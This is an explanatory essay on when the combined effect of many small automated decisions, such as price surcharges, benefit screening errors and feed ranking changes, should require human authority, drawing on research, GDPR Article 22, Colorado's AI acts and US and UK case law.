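# How Small Automated Decisions Add Up, and When the Total Should Require Human Authority

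## How minor automated decisions become large effects

An automated decision is an outcome that a computer program selects for a particular case without a person weighing that case, such as the price of a shopper's basket or the rejection of a job application. Companies and public bodies use such programs for much of their everyday sorting. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025) lists search engines that return a selection of articles, social media platforms that recommend posts, online marketplaces that sort goods, and tools that do the first screening of CVs. Some of these programs only make recommendations, and a recruiter or official formally decides. If nobody has time to review a recommendation, it effectively becomes the decision.

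A system's operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change it. The operator's policy is the rule, objective or model settings it applies to every case. For example, "charge more where demand is strong" is a policy, and adding 30 cents to one order is an application of it.

Most individual decisions made under an automated policy matter little to anyone. But a large operator makes millions of them a day, and together they can move a great deal of money, cut many people off from something they need, or change what a country reads. The question is when the combined effect should require human authority over the policy, meaning that accountable people can approve, limit, change or stop it as a whole. This is a much stronger requirement than having a person review individual cases.

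### Thresholds and units of account

People cannot review everything, so laws and internal rules usually set a consequence threshold, a level of effect above which the operator must do more, such as arrange human review, complete an impact assessment or get approval from a named body. One example in use is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the country's visa triage system, describes its prompts as mostly predefined, with yes-or-no or scaled answers. They cover whether the system influences access to rights or services, whether it uses sensitive personal data, and whether its outcomes are legally or materially significant. The study objects that such categories determine in advance which aspects of a system an institution will see.

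The same complaint applies to any threshold, because somebody has to choose the unit of account, which is the thing whose effects count against the threshold. Existing laws use several. In per-decision accounting, the test is whether a single decision seriously affects a single person. Per-system accounting covers what a deployed system does over all its decisions, including how often it errs and who bears the errors. Per-population accounting covers what changes in a society, market or electorate because an operator makes these decisions, whether or not any one person suffers serious harm.

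Suppose a grocery service prices 2 billion orders a year for 40 million customers, and its software adds 30 cents to each order. The average customer places 50 orders and pays 15 dollars more a year, and the service collects an extra 600 million dollars. This is a spread loss, a small loss to each of very many people.

If a public agency runs an automated screen over 2 million benefit renewals a year and wrongly ends 0.5% of them, 10,000 people lose money they were counting on. This is a rare grave loss, meaning a serious loss to relatively few people, caused by a small error rate over many cases.

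Finally, suppose a social media company changes how it ranks its feed before an election, and the change shifts the votes of 0.2% of 10 million voters. If all 20,000 switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin changes by 40,000 votes. This is a public effect, meaning a change in a shared condition, such as an election result or the range of news people see, rather than a private loss to any one person. The 20,000 voters may feel no loss, because they voted as they wished on the day.

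| Invented case | Counting by decision | Counting by system | Counting by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery prices | Misses it: 30 cents is trivial | Catches it if the auditor adds up money as well as errors | Catches it: 600 million dollars leaves households |
| Benefit renewals | Catches each wrongful ending, misses the error rate | Catches it best: 10,000 errors, and who bears them | Can lose it in an average |
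| Feed ranking | Misses it | Catches what the feed displays, but not the effect on the result | Catches it, if anyone can measure it |

Counting by decision works better here than its critics might expect. A caseworker who opens one of the 10,000 wrongly closed files will immediately see a serious effect on a real person. But such files are hard to find, since a reviewer who checks 100 renewals at random has about a 61% chance of seeing no wrongful closures. An auditor of the grocery service's system has the opposite problem, because nothing has malfunctioned and a report on error rates would show nothing wrong. Multiplying 30 cents up to 600 million dollars also doesn't settle the moral dispute over whether taking the money in such small amounts is as grave as the total sounds.

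### How effects outgrow addition

All three totals come from multiplying one small effect by a large number, but real effects need not grow in proportion to the number of decisions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures": a repeated answer can gain credibility, details that a person shares for separate purposes can reveal more in combination, and the same actions can have different results in a different order. Such growth is also hard to detect, because no single event stands out, other causes are at work at the same time, and an investigator has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline before measuring anything. This position paper identifies mechanisms to investigate and does not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful in itself.

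The simplest of these mechanisms is that decisions repeatedly affect the same people. A household that orders groceries four times a week pays about 62 dollars extra a year, four times the average. The stakes are higher when the decisions govern access to something. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) reports a common concern that when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, an applicant whom it happens to rate poorly may be shut out of a whole market at once.

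Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned that concern into a measure. Their term is outcome homogenization, the extent to which particular people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. For decision-makers 1 to k, whose separate failure rates are p₁ to pₖ, the measure is

H = (share of people whom all k decision-makers fail) ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

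Suppose two employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both, and H is 1. If they use identical software, half will be rejected by both, and H is 2. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% either way, so an auditor who looks at one employer at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

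*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, and with some 2,400 applications for each position, a human recruiter was unlikely to look at those again. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, and the figure was 4% among those who applied to ten. A few people would fail everywhere by chance, but for every number of applications, the observed rate was higher than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that the vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. An earlier experiment sent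 83,000 applications with invented CVs to 108 large American companies, where no single vendor did the screening. The rate of failing everywhere in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants made just one application. When the vendor ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so an applicant could still be rejected for every job they do apply for.

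Raghavan has since defended monoculture against the charge of exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one, whatever software the firms use. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and any ranking is as likely as any other. If both firms use the same ranking, a given candidate comes last, and gets no job, in 2 of the 6 possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, that candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also one chance in three. This argument seems right for jobs, and the pymetrics data do not contradict it, since they record recommendations and not hires. It does not apply to the benefit screen, because an agency that wrongly stops one claimant's payments does not open a place for somebody else.

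Small differences can also grow through feedback. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that in what researchers call performative prediction, making a prediction changes the reality the model was meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which an operator deploys a model, its predictions change its surroundings, and the operator retrains it on data from those changed surroundings.

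*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn decides where the officer goes, and if she finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. Crime in the other area goes unrecorded because no officer is there. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, patrols in proportion to crime would give A 47.6% of the officer's days, but in the model A's share falls towards zero. Even if the crime rates are equal, the long-run split is random, with odds that depend on the balls in the urn at the start.

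This is a theorem supported by simulations, not a finding about any police force. The extreme result assumes that all records come from officers on patrol, but residents report crimes too. If residents' reports and patrol records get equal weight in the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, A gets about 46.4% of the patrols, which is too little but not a runaway effect. Feedback can even shrink an effect. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating, presumably because drivers who hear of a jam take another road. The grocery service might likewise lose the customers who notice the 30 cents. The benefit screen is more worrying because, if its developers retrain it on past cases and treat every outcome that nobody appealed as correct, the mistakes against people least able to appeal become examples for the next version.

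Some small effects change almost nothing until their total crosses a threshold, as in an election. If a feed's ranking policy shifts the margin by 40,000 votes toward one candidate, she still loses an election she would have lost by 300,000 votes, but wins one she would have lost by 30,000. The policy and its effect on each voter are the same in both elections.

Social conventions can tip as well. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) starts from the theory that a committed minority, once it reaches a critical size, sets off a cascade that overturns an apparently stable norm. Earlier studies had put that size at very different levels. In the paper's model, it can be very small when people have a limited propensity to change their views, and it depends in a complicated way on the size of the groups in which people meet.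 *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments that found tipping points among human participants, including work by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted the tipping point. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which studied AI agents, the committed group needed to flip a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the language model. Because these agents are programs, and the 2026 paper warns that such simulations are still unreliable, neither figure is strong evidence about people.

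This is a problem for anyone who sets a consequence threshold, because an operator could measure the effect of a ranking change month after month, find almost nothing, and still be one small change away from a large effect.

### An old problem and a new kind of operator

The idea that small choices can add up to a large one that nobody made is much older than automated decision software. Kahn (1966) named the problem in *The tyranny of small decisions*. The economist argues, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that if a hundred consumers each choose x and the market accordingly delivers X, it does not follow that they would have voted for X. His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Residents went by car, bus or plane as each trip suited them, and so ended a service that most of them would have preferred to keep. Odum (1982), in *Environmental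 Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, found the same pattern in ecology. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, although the public would probably have chosen preservation if asked. The Florida Everglades suffered as canals, roads and wells were added one at a time. Odum wanted stronger decision-making at the upper levels of government and more people who study whole systems, but he was not hopeful, because he thought agencies get caught in their own red tape and leave matters to the lower levels by default.

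Kahn's travellers and Odum's landowners each chose separately, but an automated system lets one operator make every decision at once under a single policy. Nobody made the large decision in Ithaca, whereas someone at the grocery service can. That person may never have picked the figure of 30 cents, since software designed to increase profit can reach it without human input, but she can look up the total, which no rail passenger could do. Automation also makes mistakes more uniform. A hundred caseworkers will make many different mistakes, so a claimant who fares badly with one may fare better with another, but a faulty rule repeats the same mistake in every case that fits it, in every office, on the same day. A policy can also extend beyond one firm, as with the 42 pymetrics models that served more than one employer.

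An operator can also change every decision at once, which can help as well as harm. Hedden and Raghavan note, in favour of a single algorithm, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking. The grocery service could drop its 30 cents overnight and refund the money, whereas no one could restore the marshes of Massachusetts by changing a setting. Some losses remain even after a correction, since a claimant who lost her flat in March gains little from a better screen in June, and the winner of the election stays in office. But people can examine a single change that will reach 2 billion orders before it takes effect, an opportunity they never had in Ithaca or the Everglades.

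## The view that each decision should be judged by itself

Much of the law on automated decisions examines one person's case at a time, even though an operator can change 2 billion prices at once. This per-decision accounting gives no special protection to customers who each pay 30 cents extra, even if there are 40 million of them.

The main argument for this approach is that only individual people suffer harm. The grocery service collects an extra 600 million dollars, but the average customer loses 15 dollars over a year, and few will go without anything because of it. A claimant whose benefit wrongly stops may miss her rent. If each of the 10,000 wronged claimants lost 5,000 dollars, the total would be 50 million, a twelfth of the grocery total. Putting the grocery losses first for that reason seems to ignore why losses matter, which is their effect on the people who bear them.

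A person can also contest a single decision, which she can't do with an overall error rate of 0.5%. She may know things the agency does not, for example that she posted the form in time or that the income on her file belongs to someone with the same name. Her case has a date, a reason and a result, and an official who accepts her evidence can reverse the decision.

Operators can tell in advance whether the rule applies to them. A bank knows before launch that its software will decide on loans, but it doesn't know what the total effect will be, because that depends on how customers and competitors react, and some effects appear only after a tipping point. It seems unfair to penalise a company for a total effect it could not have foreseen.

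Finally, judging each decision by itself does not interfere with ordinary business. Shops have always changed prices, rearranged shelves and chosen what to advertise without asking permission. The grocery service handles 2 billion orders a year, so a change of one cent per order moves 20 million dollars. A threshold of 10 million dollars on the total would send almost every general price change there to an official.

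### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, takes this approach. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An operator may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

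Ending a benefit that the law grants is a legal effect, so the article covers the benefit screen if no official takes a real part in the decision. "Similarly significant" is harder to define. In guidelines revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection regulators ask whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on her, or, at the extreme, exclude her or discriminate against her. They think most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, such as a fashion shop's advert for women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. But regularly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty may have one, because she may sign up and fall further into debt. Personalised prices may also have one if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from goods or services.

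The loan example departs a little from a strict per-decision test. One loan advert does little harm, but the regulators worry about the same person seeing such adverts repeatedly. They are willing to add up small effects on one person, but not across different people.

It can also be unclear which step is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not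 explain a score it had bought and the agency would not have to. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores job applicants may be making decisions under Article 22 if recruiters rarely depart from its scores. The ruling brings more decisions under the article, but the test is still the effect on one borrower, regardless of how many people SCHUFA scores.

The EU may soon make automated decisions easier to justify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, would replace the right in Article 22 not to face an automated decision with a list of conditions under which an operator may make one. The exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract would apply even if a human could have made the decision. Until now regulators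 have read "necessary" strictly, so an operator with an effective and less intrusive alternative cannot use this exception.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that automated decisions could become easier to justify where the stakes are high. This is a fair criticism of the change to the contract exception. However, the new wording would keep the threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect on one person, and it would not replace the paragraph on human intervention.

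Article 22 remains unchanged for now. According to EDRi, a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped the package in June 2026, partly because some governments wanted it to deregulate more. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the article's final wording is still undecided.

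### Colorado's two acts

Colorado has spelled out in more detail which decisions count. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI act, SB 24-205, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. According to another law firm's advisory, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), companies that used such systems had to avoid algorithmic discrimination, write a risk management policy, complete an impact assessment before deployment and, in some cases, review the system's performance every year. The kind of decision determined whether the act covered a system, but the duties applied to the system as a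 whole.

Companies objected to the burden, and lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It drops the impact assessments, risk policies and annual reviews, and relies mainly on notices and on rights that people can use after a particular decision goes against them.

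Under the new act, a decision about a consumer is consequential if it relates to the provision of something in one of seven domains, or to the consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. The domains are education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. The act explicitly includes benefit renewals. Such a list is easy to apply, but it leaves out decisions in all other domains, however much money is involved.

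Under a separate clause, a difference in price or other terms counts only if it is reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" a person's access to one of the domains. If a landlord's software quotes one applicant a far higher rent than similar applicants, and she has to give up the flat, that decision counts. If a lender adds a dollar a month to every loan, it presumably does not, because all borrowers pay the same extra dollar and still get their loans. The general clause probably does not cover the price of a loan as part of the loan's provision, since lawmakers would then have had little reason to write a separate clause for prices.

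The act then excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, such as scheduling, customer service triage and workflow management, provided that they do not materially influence eligibility, pricing or access in one of the domains. It excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation without that condition. The difference could matter if, for example, a company's software shows a job advert almost only to men. The women who never see it lose a chance of employment, which is one of the seven domains, but on its face the advertising exclusion still applies. They would have to rely on anti-discrimination law, which the act leaves in place. The act also excludes fraud prevention, so an agency might try to escape the act by describing its benefit screen as a fraud check.

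Colorado's act applies even when the software doesn't act alone, as long as its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. A company therefore cannot avoid the act by having a recruiter click to confirm each recommendation. On this point the act goes further than Article 22, although the SCHUFA ruling has narrowed the difference.

A company that uses such software must tell people beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. That person can then ask for a human review and for instructions on how to correct wrong data. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Studies of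 human reviewers raise doubts about how reliably they do this. The company only has to provide a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it does not have to publish how often its reviewers change the result.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by that date. He may also clarify what "materially influence" means. But the lawsuit could delay enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the court granted a joint request from xAI and the attorney general and ordered him not to enforce the old act or its replacement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The act could therefore be in force for a while before anyone can enforce it. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, also proposed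 a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower act. Arnold & Porter still advises companies to prepare for January.

California's rules, adopted in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy act, work in a similar way. They apply to a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. The list does not include insurance or public benefits, and advertising does not count. The software must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, whereas in Colorado a ranking that a person takes into account can be enough. California's rules are stricter in other respects. Arnold & Porter points out that Californians can opt out of automated decisions, a right that Colorado's new act does not give. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it provides a suitable human appeal. California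 also requires businesses that automate significant decisions to carry out a risk assessment, which is part of what Colorado dropped.

### The three invented cases in Colorado

The grocery surcharge fails Colorado's test because groceries are not one of the seven domains, every order costs the same 30 cents more, and hardly anyone loses access to food over 15 dollars a year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Colorado's separate privacy act covers "essential goods and services", but that act concerns profiling behind decisions to provide or deny them, and the grocery service does not deny them to anyone. A defender of per-decision accounting would be content with this outcome. They would argue that customers who dislike the price can shop elsewhere, and that if they have nowhere else to go, the real problem is a lack of competition, which other laws address.

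The benefit screen is a much better fit. All 10,000 people whose renewals it wrongly ended would receive an explanation within 30 days and could ask for a human review. The errors are also much easier to find by checking only the ended renewals. If the screen ends 100,000 renewals in all, a reviewer who picks from these at random will find an error in about one of every ten files, compared with one in 200 among all renewals. If people who know they qualify are more likely to complain, the share of errors among complaints will be even higher.

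But the reviews may never reveal the pattern. If one in 20 of the 10,000 wronged claimants asks for a review and wins, reviewers correct 500 cases, and 9,500 people still don't get their money. Nobody has to find the single fault that caused all the errors, though an impact assessment or annual review of the kind required in 2024 might have revealed it. It is also unclear whether a public agency would have to send the explanations. The act places that duty on a "person doing business in Colorado", and an agency might argue that it is not one, even though the act's list of domains includes public benefits.

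The act does not cover the change to the social media feed, because none of its seven domains includes news or elections. The exclusions for search, recommendations and content moderation also suggest that lawmakers did not want the act to cover such services. This outcome is harder to defend than the one for groceries. A defender can fairly call 15 dollars a small loss, but an election result matters greatly to the whole country, and no decision about one voter's feed will ever look important enough to count. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha has called this kind of difficulty the "threshold problem".

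### Losses too small to contest

A right to contest a decision is worth little if using it costs more than the loss. Nobody will hire a lawyer to recover 15 dollars, so even if the surcharge were unlawful, the grocery service could collect 600 million dollars without any customer going to court. This is the main objection to per-decision accounting, and the best reply is the class action, a lawsuit in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If the lawyers and technical experts cost 20 million dollars, that is 50 cents per customer, so the claims become worth bringing, and each still rests on one person's loss.

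Automation can make class actions easier. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer together for sex discrimination. Local managers had decided pay and promotions, and the Court saw nothing that connected their reasons. If a single program had made those decisions, it could have provided that connection, and experts could have tested it once for everyone.

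It can also make them harder. If the grocery service used a chatbot that gave every customer a different offer and a different explanation, a judge might decide that the customers had too little in common to sue together. Many chatbots also vary their answers at random, so two people in the same position may be treated differently, which makes it hard to prove what a fair system would have done for either of them.

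Sometimes a court can establish how many people a system harmed but not which ones. Suppose an agency ended benefits for 100,000 people, and statistics show that 10,000 of those decisions were wrong, but the agency has lost the records that would identify them. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed a solution for similar cases about toxic products, in which it is often impossible to say whose cancer a chemical caused. Under his proposal, the court would calculate the damages for 10,000 people and divide them among all 100,000, so that each receives a tenth of a full award. Nobody who wrongly lost a benefit would be fully compensated, and 90,000 people would get money they were not due, but the agency would pay for the harm it did and no more. Judges have been reluctant to do this without legislation. The method also no longer really judges each decision by itself, since the court has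 proof about the group but not about any individual in it.

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by prohibiting a practice outright. Massachusetts forbids employers to require a lie detector test, and a job applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS, claiming that software which assessed his video interview amounted to one. On that theory, every applicant whose interview the software assessed has the same claim, and none of them has to prove that they would otherwise have been hired.

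However, a class action usually only combines claims that people already have. Raising a price by 30 cents is generally lawful, so the grocery customers would need to allege some other wrong, such as deception or collusion. Tenants who sued RealPage, whose software many landlords use to set rents, alleged that the landlords were colluding through it. Many companies' contracts also send disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions, and American courts generally enforce these clauses.

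The Colorado General Assembly did not create a new right to sue either. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to explain and review decisions, and until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must usually give it 60 days to do so. The 2026–27 budget provides 46,190 dollars for this work, based on an assumed need for four-tenths of a full-time post. The penalties could still be large. Arnold & Porter puts the maximum at 20,000 dollars per violation, so if a court treated 10,000 missing explanations as separate violations, the limit would be 200 million dollars. Counting violations this way also adds up individual wrongs, but it depends on the attorney general having the time and the will to bring the case.

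Two judgments from 2021 limit class actions further. TransUnion, an American credit agency, placed alerts on the credit files of people whose first and last names matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such an alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm from the alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of misleading alert in their files but could not claim damages for it in federal court. The ruling would not stop the grocery customers, because losing even a small amount of money is a concrete harm. But people whom a faulty screen has wrongly marked as ineligible, and who have not yet lost anything,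 could not claim damages merely for the risk of a loss, though they might be able to ask a court to prevent it.

In Lloyd v Google, the UK Supreme Court considered a claim that Google had secretly tracked iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than 4 million people in England and Wales and suggested 750 pounds for each, about 3 billion pounds in total. To avoid examining everyone's browsing history, he asked for the same sum for each person for losing control of their data. The judges unanimously rejected this. They held that, under the data protection act then in force, a claimant had to show financial or other material damage, or distress, and also how Google had misused that person's data. What Lloyd could say about every member of the group was too trivial to justify any compensation. He could have asked for a ruling that Google had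 broken the law and left people to claim individually afterwards, but few would have found an individual claim worth the cost.

British competition law is more generous, because since 2015 a tribunal has been able to award a total sum in a collective case without working out each person's loss. Parliament could in principle extend this to other small losses, including some that automated systems cause. That change would not help with the election, because the 20,000 voters whose choices changed have no private losses for a court to add up.

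## The view that the system should be judged as a whole

The officials who run the benefit screen decide how sure the software must be before it stops anyone's payments, which records it uses and how much money it should save. The individual outcomes follow from those choices, and the officials never decide to stop a particular claimant's payments. Per-system accounting therefore holds them responsible for what they chose. A claimant can prove that the agency was wrong about her, but nothing in her file shows whether 10,000 errors in 2 million renewals is a good record, or whether another rule would have made half as many. Regulators similarly approve a drug on its results across all the patients in a trial, although nobody can say beforehand which patients will suffer a side effect.

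### How a cut-off trades one error for another

Suppose 120,000 of the 2 million claimants no longer qualify. The screen scores every renewal from 0 to 100, with higher scores for people who seem less likely to qualify. It ends the benefit at a score of 70 or more, though the agency could have set the cutoff at 60 or 80 instead.

| Cut-off | Benefits ended | Wrongly ended | Wrongly renewed | All errors |
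|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 130,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| 70 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 80 | 74,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 54,000 |

The screen is 98% accurate with a cut-off of either 60 or 70, but the lower cut-off wrongly ends benefits for 15,000 more people. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 80 would let 6,000 more people who qualify keep their benefits, along with 20,000 more who do not. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but the agency would still have to choose a cut-off.

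The right place depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a claimant no longer qualifies, W the cost of wrongly ending a benefit and R the cost of wrongly renewing one. Ending the benefit then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and renewing it has an expected cost of p × R. Ending it is better only if

p > W ÷ (W + R).

If the agency regards a wrongful ending as three times as bad as a wrongful renewal, it should end a benefit only when p is above 75%. Of the 26,000 claimants who score between 70 and 79, 20,000 (77%) no longer qualify, so the agency would end benefits for everyone in that range. If it regards a wrongful ending as four times as bad, the limit rises to 80% and the agency would renew those benefits. Engineers can estimate p, but they cannot determine from data whether three or four is the right number.

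If a reviewer opens the file of a qualified claimant who scored 74, she will see the mistake and correct it. But she won't see from that file that avoiding the same mistake for everyone in that position would mean paying 20,000 people who don't qualify. Even if she reviewed all 2 million files perfectly, she wouldn't know what a different cut-off would have done unless somebody reran the scores. A large random sample would at least reveal both error rates, but an auditor who counts errors across a sample is already judging the system as a whole.

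Complaints are also biased evidence, because hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they are still receiving. An agency that learned only from appeals would keep raising the cut-off, and one that learned only from audits of overpayments would keep lowering it. American welfare offices had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the federal government threatened to penalise states that paid people too much but not states that wrongly turned people away. Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky described it in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983).

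Reviewers also can't tell from single files which groups the errors affect most. If claimants with casual jobs make up a tenth of the 2 million but account for half of the 10,000 wrongful endings, the screen's rate of wrongful endings is 2.5% for them and about 0.28% for everyone else. Each file covers only one person, so reviewers have to compare the groups to find this ninefold difference.

### Mashaw and Mathews v. Eldridge

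Lawyers were debating whether to judge such systems as a whole long before machine learning. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, studied how the American government decides who is too disabled to work. Mashaw (1973) reviewed disability benefits, veterans' pensions and several other programmes in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) describes three ideals for a benefit programme. It could weigh each claim in a hearing, as a court does, or let professionals decide what each client needs, as a clinic does. It could also try to make accurate decisions at the lowest total cost, counting both errors and administration. Mashaw called this third ideal bureaucratic rationality and thought it could be a genuine form of justice. Good management, with clear instructions and regular checks on samples of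 decisions, affects all claimants, while appeals reach only some of them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned the same programme. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and his payments stopped. He argued that the constitution entitled him to a hearing first, as the Court had decided for welfare recipients two years earlier. By six votes to two, the justices disagreed. To decide what procedure is due, they said, a court should weigh three things:

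1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The majority held that the risk of error should be judged over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". They expected hearings to add little, because disability decisions usually rested on doctors' written reports. They also thought the typical claimant was less desperate than someone on welfare, although they conceded that he could wait more than a year for a hearing and a decision.

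A procedure judged by its usual results can still harm people whose cases are exceptions, and Eldridge himself may have been one of them. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed. Mashaw also criticised the ruling, in an article published the same year, for concentrating on accuracy and neglecting values such as dignity and equality.

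When applied to an automated system, the justices' test can give an agency good reason to refuse everyone a hearing but no excuse for failing to test its software, a result the justices had no reason to consider. Suppose a hearing before each of the agency's 100,000 endings would cost 1,000 dollars and prevent half of the 10,000 errors, and each error costs the claimant 5,000 dollars. The hearings would cost 100 million dollars and prevent losses of 25 million. With 1,000 endings and the same error rate, they would cost 1 million and prevent losses of 250,000. Hearings cost four times the losses they prevent in both cases, because both amounts grow in proportion to the number of endings. But testing the software costs roughly the same however many people it handles. If a test costs 1 million dollars and leads to a correction that prevents half of the errors, it would cost four times the losses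 it prevents for 1,000 endings, but only one twenty-fifth of them for 100,000.

Any such calculation needs an error rate, which can be hard to obtain. The parties in Eldridge's case disagreed about how often the agency's decisions were overturned. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not think that statistics alone could settle whether the process was fair.

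An error rate also assumes that there is a right answer. Fox (1994) objected that the disability programme relied on management procedures to make its decisions objective, although it is questionable whether disability can be objectively determined at all. If two careful doctors disagree about whether a man with back pain can work, an auditor who marks one of them wrong is measuring whether that doctor agrees with the auditor. This problem is serious for disability benefits but much less so for benefits that depend on income, because wage records can usually show who qualified.

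### Douek on content moderation

Social media companies also apply rules to enormous numbers of cases, and the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the fullest argument for judging their moderation as a system. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how platforms moved from what she calls "posts-as-trumps", which put the speaker's right to an individual post above other interests, to balancing interests across the whole service. A company that does this must also decide which mistakes it prefers. When the large platforms sent moderators home in March 2020 and relied more on software, they warned users that more legitimate posts would come down. They had chosen a higher rate of this error before the affected posts existed.

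Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that most discussion of moderation relies on a misleading comparison with courts, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and the obvious remedy for a bad decision is an appeal. Douek thinks the important decisions come earlier, for example when a company designs its detection software or decides how many moderators to hire for each language. Appeals cannot correct these decisions. A user who wins an appeal gets her post back, but the software that removed it may go on removing similar ones. Appeals also may not help somebody harassed by a post that stayed up, or a user who doesn't know that the company has been showing her posts to fewer people. Douek wants lawmakers to regulate the structure and procedures of moderation instead. She suggests, for example, that platforms publish yearly plans and report on whether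 they followed them.

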